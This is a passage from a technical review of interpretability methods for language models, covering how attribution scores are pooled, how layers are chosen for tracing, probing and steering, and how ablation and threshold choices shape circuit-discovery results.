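But even the probability of all the pieces isn't quite the probability of the word, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) and Oh and Schuler (2024) pointed out in research on reading times. Such research uses a word's probability to predict how long people take to read it. Many language models have tokens that include the space before a word but not the space after it, so the probability of the token " sun" also covers "sunlight" and "sunroom". The corrected formula is

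P(word) = P(pieces) × P(a new word starts after them) / P(a new word starts before them).

Suppose the model gives " sun" a probability of 0.3, and then a probability of 0.6 that the next token starts a new word rather than continuing this one. Before " sun", the probability that the next token would start a new word was 0.9. The corrected probability of " sun" is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.2, a third lower than the uncorrected one. We divide by 0.9 because the probability that the previous word ended is already counted in that word's probability.

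An analyst explaining the prediction of a whole word should include these two boundary terms, because the context can affect them too. Probability theory determines the probability of a word, but it does not determine how to pool the attribution scores of input words. The right way to pool them depends on what the analyst wants to know.

### From tokens to sentences

For long prompts, analysts often score whole sentences. Suppose the token scores add up to 1.0 in a 5-token sentence and 2.0 in a 25-token sentence. The longer sentence ranks higher by sum, but the shorter one ranks higher by mean (0.2 versus 0.08). The sum is the natural choice for estimating which sentence would change the answer most if deleted. The mean shows which sentence has more influence per token, which may be more useful for shortening a prompt.

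*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses attention weights to predict the effect of removing parts of a prompt. AT2 did better than a gradient method that scored each sentence by adding the L1 norms of its tokens. That sum favours long sentences, which might have put the gradient method at a disadvantage. But AT2 also did better when scoring individual tokens, which requires no pooling over the input, so the pooling rule can't fully explain the result.

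*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces how a prompt affects a model's answer through the sentences the model writes in between. For each pair of sentences, the method takes the mean of the scores that every token in the earlier sentence has for every token in the later one. It then sets any negative mean to zero, because negative values made the later calculations unstable.

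The order of averaging scores and setting negative ones to zero matters. If two tokens in a sentence score +0.9 and −1.0 for a later token, their average is −0.05, which becomes zero. Setting the negative score to zero first would give an average of 0.45.

Walker and Ewetz applied their method to scores from several attribution methods. For those that perturb the input, they replaced whole sentences at once instead of averaging token scores. This can give different scores from replacing one token at a time, for example when a sentence contains two words that are each enough to produce the answer. Comparing the attribution methods in their results is therefore partly comparing ways of pooling. Their main comparison, with and without the graph, avoids this problem because it keeps the attribution method and the pooling the same.

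Pooling over the output is less of a problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues average attention over the tokens of the generated text, while many earlier methods add up the scores. For any one output, both methods give the same ranking of input sentences, because averaging divides every total by the same number of tokens. The rankings can differ when an analyst combines outputs of different lengths.

### A result that held under two rules

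Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, checked whether their results depended on pooling. They gave language models prompts with at least ten worked examples, and all but one example fitted two different rules. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number, but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only adding two. A good attribution method should give the decisive example one of the two highest scores.

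Among the gradient-based methods, the gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst. The researchers summed each example's token scores, and the overall trends stayed the same when they used the maximum instead. Averaging each example's token embeddings before computing scores also made little difference, except for gradient times input on one task.

This is good evidence that their ranking of the methods didn't depend on the pooling rule in these experiments. But in most of the tasks, all the examples in a prompt followed the same template and were about equally long, so summing would have given little advantage to any one of them.

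In a further test, an instruction-following version of Google's Gemma 2 wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers measured how much of the total attribution for the answer went to that reasoning rather than to the examples:

| Method | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 35.4% | 19.2% |
| Gradient times input | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 42.9% | 7.5% |
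| Erasure | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Erasure removes a whole passage at once, so it has no scores to pool and its result is the same under any pooling method. With integrated gradients, the reasoning's share of the attribution falls by more than 80% when scores are pooled by maximum instead of by sum.

Length alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose there are ten examples of 12 tokens each and 90 tokens of reasoning, and every token has the same score. Summing the scores in each passage gives the reasoning 90/210 of the total, or 43 percent. Taking the maximum in each passage instead gives it 1/11, or 9 percent.

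The gradient norm still did best under both rules at placing the decisive example among the top two, with 37.6 percent under the sum and 33.3 percent under the maximum. But an analyst who used integrated gradients to measure how much the model's answer depended on its written reasoning could report a large or a small share, depending on the rule.

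## Choosing the layer at which importance is measured

Pooling gives each word one score per layer, and large models have dozens of layers. The analyst has to choose which layers to use and, if there are several, how to combine their scores. Researchers also use layer-by-layer scores to argue about where in a model a behaviour resides. That is a separate question, because the layer whose scores best identify the important words may not be the layer that produces the behaviour, or the best layer at which to change it.

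### Reading one layer or combining several

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with the token for unrecognised words and measured the effect on the prediction. They then compared these effects with the attention weights at the position the model predicts from. The rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, so the weights there were a fair guide to the important words. It fell to 0.10 in layer 2 and −0.11 in layer 3, where the weights were useless as a guide, and recovered only to 0.29 by layer 6.

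Attention weights in higher layers are harder to interpret because earlier layers have already mixed the positions. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout addresses this by tracing the weights back to the input. Suppose a two-layer model reads "tired script" from left to right and predicts from the second position. In layer 1, "tired" can attend only to itself, while "script" gives a weight of 0.8 to "tired" and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, "script" gives 0.4 to "tired" and 0.6 to itself.

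1. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so part of the old vector survives. Rollout assumes that half does. It halves every attention weight and adds 0.5 to the weight each position gives itself. The weights for "script" become 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in layer 2.
2. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route from an input word to the final vector. "Tired" can reach it in layer 2 (1 × 0.2 = 0.2) or in layer 1 (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32).
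3. It adds up the routes. "Tired" gets 0.52 and "script" gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The weights in layer 2 alone put "script" first, but rollout puts "tired" first. The assumption in step 1 matters too:

| Share of the old vector that survives | "tired" | "script" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 80 percent | 0.23 | 0.77 |

In Abnar and Zuidema's model, rollout through all six layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of replacing words. The raw weights in layer 1 did almost as well, but an analyst could not have known beforehand to choose that layer. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout favours early words in models that process text from left to right, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

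Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, compared single layers with rollout in a BERT model trained on film reviews. They replaced attention weights with the norms of the weighted vectors, following Kobayashi and colleagues. They then included more of each layer's machinery, namely the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward, and two normalisation steps, which rescale the result. These are the rank correlations with a gradient-based score:

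| Parts included | Layer 1 | Layer 6 alone | Layer 12 alone | Rollout to layer 6 | Rollout to layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With residual connection | −0.48 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| With both normalisation steps too | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Combining layers clearly raised the correlation, but the result depended heavily on what was combined. Rollout of ordinary attention weights, with half of each vector surviving, gave −0.24. Including the first normalisation step without the second gave −0.21, probably because extreme weights in the two steps largely cancel. If a paper reports only that it "used rollout", the correlation could therefore be almost anywhere between −0.24 and 0.77.

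The gradient-based score was the L2 norm of gradient times input, so a high correlation shows only that two unsigned scores agree, not that either is faithful. Rollout also does not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it gives the same map whichever label has the highest logit.

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) avoids combining layers. It applies the model's output layer directly to a token's vector, takes the logit for the answer of interest, and multiplies it by the norm of the token's input embedding. Abbasi et al. tested this at every layer of RoBERTa on sentences where one word determines the correct verb form, such as "sister" in "The sister of doctors writes". In higher layers, the logits for the correct verb form identified the deciding word better,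 while the logits for the incorrect form identified it less well.

The logit for the word "plural" identified the deciding words better than any of the methods being tested. Its average precision at layer 7 was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the embedding norm alone (a score of 1 means the deciding word always ranks first). But a noun's vector could resemble "plural" because it encodes grammatical number, whether or not the model uses that information to choose the verb. Scores that agree well with grammar at some layer are therefore weak evidence about what drives the prediction.

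Abbasi and colleagues also removed the top-scoring words from film reviews and measured how far BERT's confidence fell. The average drop was 0.37 for integrated gradients, 0.42 for their own method and 0.57 for DecompX, which carries whole vectors through the layers instead of reducing them to one number per layer, as rollout does.

### Causal tracing and the location of facts

Scores for words, even when read at layer 15, don't show that layer 15 does anything important. To find out where a model recalls facts, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

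1. In the clean run, the researcher stores the model's internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts one activation back to its clean value.

That activation's score is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of the feedforward blocks peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last token of the subject.

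Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much this result depended on three choices: how to corrupt the prompt, how many layers to restore at once and how to measure the effect. They used 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple, so that they could swap one subject for the other instead of adding noise.

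The feedforward blocks showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise. The two corruptions measure partly different things, since a swap preserves whatever the two subjects have in common, such as being a landmark, while noise destroys that as well. But noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, swapping numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper, and in multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

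The measure of the effect changed which token seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference between right and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and probability, as in the original study, the last token has the larger total. Replacing probability with the logit difference, while keeping the noise, gives the middle tokens the larger total.

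Meng and colleagues had also restored several adjacent feedforward blocks at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each block separately and adding up the effects. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

An invented example shows how probabilities can produce such a gap. A model chooses between two answers, and corruption leaves the right one 4 logits behind, with a probability of 1.8 percent. Restoring either of two layers adds 2 logits and raises the probability to 11.9 percent, a gain of 10.1 points. Restoring both raises it to 50 percent, a gain of 48.2 points, which is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. In logits, the joint gain is exactly the sum. But Zhang and Nanda found that windows usually gave higher peaks with logit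 differences too, so the use of probabilities can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that a window may also keep corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or that several layers may work together. In either case, the result describes the window as a whole and cannot support a claim about its middle layer.

Zhang and Nanda investigated why noise causes trouble in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention, but with noise on the second "John" they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing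 information, although Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

The same sentences showed a weakness of probability as a measure. After a swap, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against the right answer could lower it by at most 0.03. One such head had an effect of −0.022, just short of the cut-off of about −0.027, though the logit difference did detect it. The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed at least two of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first two names found all three with nearly every method and measure.

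Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, measuring logit differences, and restoring single layers before trying windows of layers. These are sensible defaults, but they limit what is measured, since a logit difference does not capture the effect of components that raise or lower both answers' logits equally.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues supported their tracing results with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feedforward block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They edited a middle layer, and the edits worked. If a fact is stored where the trace peaks, editing should work best there.

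Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one at various layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits in layers 4–9 could still change those facts.

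ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

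This is strong evidence against using a fact's trace to choose where to edit it. It also weakens the common reverse argument, that a successful edit confirms a claim about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that optimised edits to 16 attention heads made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it, even though the claim that truthfulness was located in those heads did not hold up.

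Tracing may still be right about where information about a fact passes through the model. A later layer can override what earlier layers have written, and an earlier layer can change what later layers receive, so an edit can succeed at a layer other than the one where the tracing effect peaks. Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing and editing estimate different quantities, so neither can confirm or refute the other. The claim that a fact is "stored in layer 15" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that layer 15 carries the information, that it is the only layer that does, or that editing it would change what the model outputs about the fact.

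Newer results vary with the model and the editing method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of the model LLaDA, but only 0.33 across those of Dream. The 0.98 does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing and editing success can correlate across layers when averaged over many facts, even if the trace of a particular fact does not predict where editing that fact works best. In *Behemoth* (2026), which uses models trained on synthetic facts, patching identified the layers where ROME worked best but not those where fine-tuning worked best.

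Even for a single fact, the layer where a trace peaks may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a prompt calling it an iconic structure. Three prompts only illustrate the problem, but a claim about where a model stores a fact should at least hold when the prompt is reworded.

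### Layers for probes and steering

Probes and steering also raise the problem of choosing a layer. Steering adds a vector to a layer's activations to change the model's behaviour, and researchers often assume that a layer where a probe works well is a good layer to steer.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared the best layers for probing and steering in three multimodal models. The best layers for steering were all between 48 and 74 percent of the way through the model, but the best layers for probing were at 29, 81 and 100 percent. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer where probes did well had no effect on behaviour. The change appeared at that layer but faded within a few layers, whereas steering a range of layers produced a change that lasted to the output. A probe's success at a layer therefore shows that information is present there, but leaves open whether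 changing it there will affect behaviour.

There may not be a single best layer for steering either. Researchers usually try every layer and keep the one with the largest average effect. *Where to Steer* (2026) instead predicts a layer for each prompt. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the geometry of the activations to narrow the search to three candidate layers. In its best setting, these candidates typically matched the best layer from the full search, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. However, they did much worse than the full search for survival instinct in a Llama model.

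In some cases the layer hardly matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC for a given concept varied by at most 0.04 across the layers from three-eighths of the way through each model onwards. A difference this small is weak evidence that the concept is located at the layer with the highest score.

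### Picking the best layer after looking

The highest score among a model's layers is partly due to chance. Suppose 32 layers are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a researcher tests a probe at each on 200 examples. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 77 percent on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best layer's score is still biased upwards. The same bias affects claims that a circuit occupies a certain band of layers, or that refusal is located at a certain depth, if the researchers chose the layers after seeing the scores.

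The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its score on another. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, compared this procedure with choosing and scoring the layer on the same data in 36 cases. Using separate data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed to beat the model's output turned out to be clearly worse, while in 11 others the intermediate layer was still better.

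The inflation was smaller in some studies of language models. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), it averaged between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared validation results with results on separate test data in 12 models and found an average gap of 4.3 percent and a maximum of 14.1 percent. An analyst can't know in advance how large the inflation will be in a new study.

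A fair estimate of the chosen layer's score does not show that the layer is special. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its selection on 50 splits of the data and chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. These results support the claim that the later layers contain the information, but not that it resides in layer 30 specifically.

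Counting how often a layer is best can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT, which have 12 layers each, and found that the last layer was never the best in eight combinations of model and type of bias. If all the layers were equally good and the combinations independent, that would happen about half the time. The study also found that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations. This is stronger evidence that the layers differ, because under the same assumptions it would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

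The direction of the bias also matters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether a probe for unclear questions still worked on new types of data, and picked the best layer for each type after seeing the results. This could only make the probe look better, so it cannot explain the weak results the study reported. If the study had claimed that the probe worked well everywhere, the same procedure would have undermined that claim.

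Even a difference that survives on new data may not come from what the model has learned. The largest surviving advantage in the EEG study was 0.202, but an untrained copy of the model showed a similar pattern across its layers, so the researchers attributed the advantage to the model's architecture. Probing an untrained copy is an easy check that could help with language models too.

Choosing a layer on separate data can also go wrong when those data differ from the cases of interest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard procedure selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and these probes were close to useless on most tests. The researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play examples, and reported both sets of results. The layer-5 probe scored between 0.29 and 0.51 on the tests, while the layer-36 probe scored between 0.00 and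 0.96. A reader who saw only one test at layer 36 could conclude that the lie detector was nearly perfect or always wrong, depending on the test.

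## Ablation, averaging and thresholds in circuit discovery

Even a correct claim about a layer may not identify which of its parts produce a behaviour. Circuit discovery looks for a small set of components and connections that can carry out the behaviour on its own. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda later used these sentences too. The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

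Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", GPT-2 small gives the indirect object, "Mary", a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and another group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the right answer's logit, and backup heads that copy the name only when researchers disable the usual ones. Because of these backups, the measured effect of one head depends on which others the researcher has ablated.

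### From scores to a circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. Automated methods typically go through these steps:

1. Describe the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an edge is a connection through which one node reads the output of an earlier one.
2. Write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted one lacks the information it needs. Changing the second "John" to "Sally", for instance, leaves no reason to prefer "Mary".
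3. Score each edge by replacing its activation with the value from the corrupted prompt and recording the change in the output.
4. Average each edge's score over all the prompt pairs.
5. Keep the edges with the highest scores.
6. Test the resulting circuit by replacing the activations on every edge outside it. The closer the output stays to that of the whole model, the more faithful the circuit.

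Step 2 already limits what researchers can study. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched pairs are feasible for templated sentences but much harder to construct for natural text.

Step 3 is expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring all of them on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore estimated the effects with a method called edge attribution patching. The score of an edge is

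(z′ − z) · g,

where z is its activation on the clean prompt, z′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and g the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation. If z is (1, 2), z′ is (0, 1) and g is (0.5, 0.1), the score is −0.6, so the replacement should lower the output measure by about 0.6. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges for a pair of prompts. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over prompt pairs and kept the top k edges.

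In a small four-layer model, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, the method matched circuits found by hand better overall than ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time and measures each effect exactly. But such a match is weak evidence of accuracy, since the people who found the circuits also had to choose an ablation and a cut-off.

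Edge attribution patching also gives an edge no credit if the gradient is flat at the clean prompt, a weakness that integrated gradients was designed to fix. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) added integrated gradients to the method, averaging the gradient over five points between the corrupted and the clean input. On six tasks, the new version's circuits were at least as faithful as the original's. One of the largest improvements was on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The new version was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit, though it did not consistently estimate exact effects with less error.

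Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a replaced activation, rather than to the component itself. They compute the next term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature, and divide its size by the size of the straight-line estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 and the curvature term is −0.5. The ratio is 1.25 and the corrected score is −0.1, so even the sign of the original estimate was unreliable. An analyst can check this ratio for every component and correct only the scores with a high ratio.

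### Six choices in one ablation

Steps 3 and 6 both depend on an ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that together define one:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads and feedforward blocks, or single neurons |
| What to replace | A node's whole output, a single edge, or a full path from input to output |
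| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average activation, or an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Disrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including those by Wang and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, no two had made the same six choices.

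Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for indirect object identification to see how much the choices matter. Wang and colleagues had replaced every node outside the circuit with its average activation, computed separately for each token position. They didn't set the nodes to zero because later components may rely on a node's usual level of activity. They took the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name belongs in a certain place but not which name it is. In their original test, the circuit kept 87 percent of the whole model's logit difference between the two names.

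Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when the researchers ablated all token positions instead of sparing the ones named in the circuit. Across the combinations, some scores were above 100 percent and others were below 0. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model does, so the circuit presumably leaves out something that reduces this lead. A score below 0 means that the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

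Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates edges and treats each position separately. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent. If they had run this test, they might have trusted the circuit less or chosen different edges.

The averaging in the final score matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing a percentage. The alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Take two invented prompts:

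| | Whole model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 137.5% |

The circuit recovers 89 percent of the average logit difference, but the average of the two percentages is 137.5 percent. Averaging the percentages from individual prompts also gave substantially higher scores in the real data. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the whole model barely prefers either name and the analyst divides by a number close to zero. Even without these outliers, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

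Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One was for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations in the rest of the model with those from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit never produced the right answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but the other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit did far better when they used average activations instead. The original study sought only to find where the model recalls the fact, so the low score does not refute it.

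### When the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues explained why the choices matter using a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a tool called Tracr compiled a short program into its weights. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart.

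This edge carries positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the positions, so the edge seems essential. An earlier study scored three automated methods against the circuit implied by replacement with zeros, although the methods themselves used or approximated replacement with activations from other prompts. None of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit implied by replacement from other prompts, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

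They concluded that "The ablation partly determines the task." For the sentence about Mary and John, replacing activations with zeros means the circuit must include everything the model needs, including whatever tells it that a name comes next. Average activations already supply that information, so the circuit only has to include the parts that pick the right name. The estimand objection applies again, and it is persuasive here because a reader could reasonably want either answer.

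It does not cover the number of sentences used to compute the average activation, though. The score also rose with that number, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven sentences per template. Nobody is interested in a circuit's performance relative to a seven-sentence average for its own sake. The small sample introduces approximation error, which using more sentences would reduce.

The replacement value can also determine whether a small effect seems real. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to test whether five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters copy rare and common words with different circuits. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range improved copying slightly more in that range than in others. This advantage was significant when the researchers replaced the other edges with activations from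 corrupted prompts, but not when they used average activations, and it almost disappeared when they used zeros. The test with zeros is less informative because it reduced the larger models to near chance, while the test with averages left them working.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they tested a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components instead of only the selected edges. In earlier work on indirect object identification, the stricter edge-by-edge test gave the higher scores. These results don't conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measures, but they show that no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

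One response is to prove that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of replacement values, instead of testing a sample of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to do this, but the analyst still has to choose the range.

### Variation between prompts and datasets

The circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

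An average can still be fairly precise with variation of this size. If an edge has a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.01, or 5 percent of the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 12.5 percent of the mean. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in how the model processes the prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification was more faithful for one order of the two names than for the other, so the model may not treat the two orders alike.

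The choice of average matters when an edge's score varies across prompts. Suppose an edge scores 1 on 40 prompts and 0 on the other 60. Its mean is 0.4, which could easily put it in the circuit, but its median is 0. An analyst who uses the median gets a circuit for the typical prompt and may omit a mechanism that the model uses on 40 percent of the prompts.

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much whole circuits change. They ran edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of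 them.

They varied the data in three ways. A bootstrap draws prompts at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The researchers also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the last two columns leave that task out of all three averages:

| Change to the data | Overlap, as published | Circuit error, as published | Overlap without subject–verb task | Circuit error without subject–verb task |
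|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction differs from the whole model's. The published error for paraphrases is low largely because one task is missing, and the Llama circuits did badly on that task. The published overlaps for the other two rows also include a 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. In a related comparison, GPT-2 small's circuit for that task usually consisted of a single edge, which leaves little room for circuits to differ.

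The low overlap under the bootstrap is surprising, because resampling a dataset should change the circuit about as much as drawing a new dataset of the same size. For the base Llama model on indirect object identification, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap but 0.15 with new datasets. The data in the two tests may therefore have differed in some other way, such as size or composition. These results show that circuits can change a lot when the data change, but they are weak evidence that resampling is more disruptive than new data.

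### How a threshold magnifies small differences

A cut-off turns a continuous score into a yes or a no. Here are invented average scores for six edges in two samples of prompts:

| Edge | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.28 | 0.28 |

No score changes by more than 0.02, and the two columns correlate above 0.99. But if the analyst keeps the top three edges, the circuit is A, B and C in one sample and A, B and D in the other. These circuits share two of four edges, an overlap of 0.5. Keeping the top two gives an overlap of 1, because the cut-off then falls in the wide gap between B and the rest. A circuit that looks unstable may therefore have a stable core, plus edges chosen arbitrarily from near-ties.

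Connections between edges can magnify the difference further. An edge is useless if it receives no input or its output goes unused, so Hanna and colleagues removed such edges after making their selection. On subject–verb agreement, this left no edges in the 100- and 200-edge circuits from plain edge attribution patching, because the method had given a low score to the connection from the input to the first feedforward block, which the circuits needed. They got more faithful circuits by adding edges with a greedy search than by keeping the top-scoring ones. Selecting by signed scores would also have given circuits that performed better, but would have left out components that work against the right answer.

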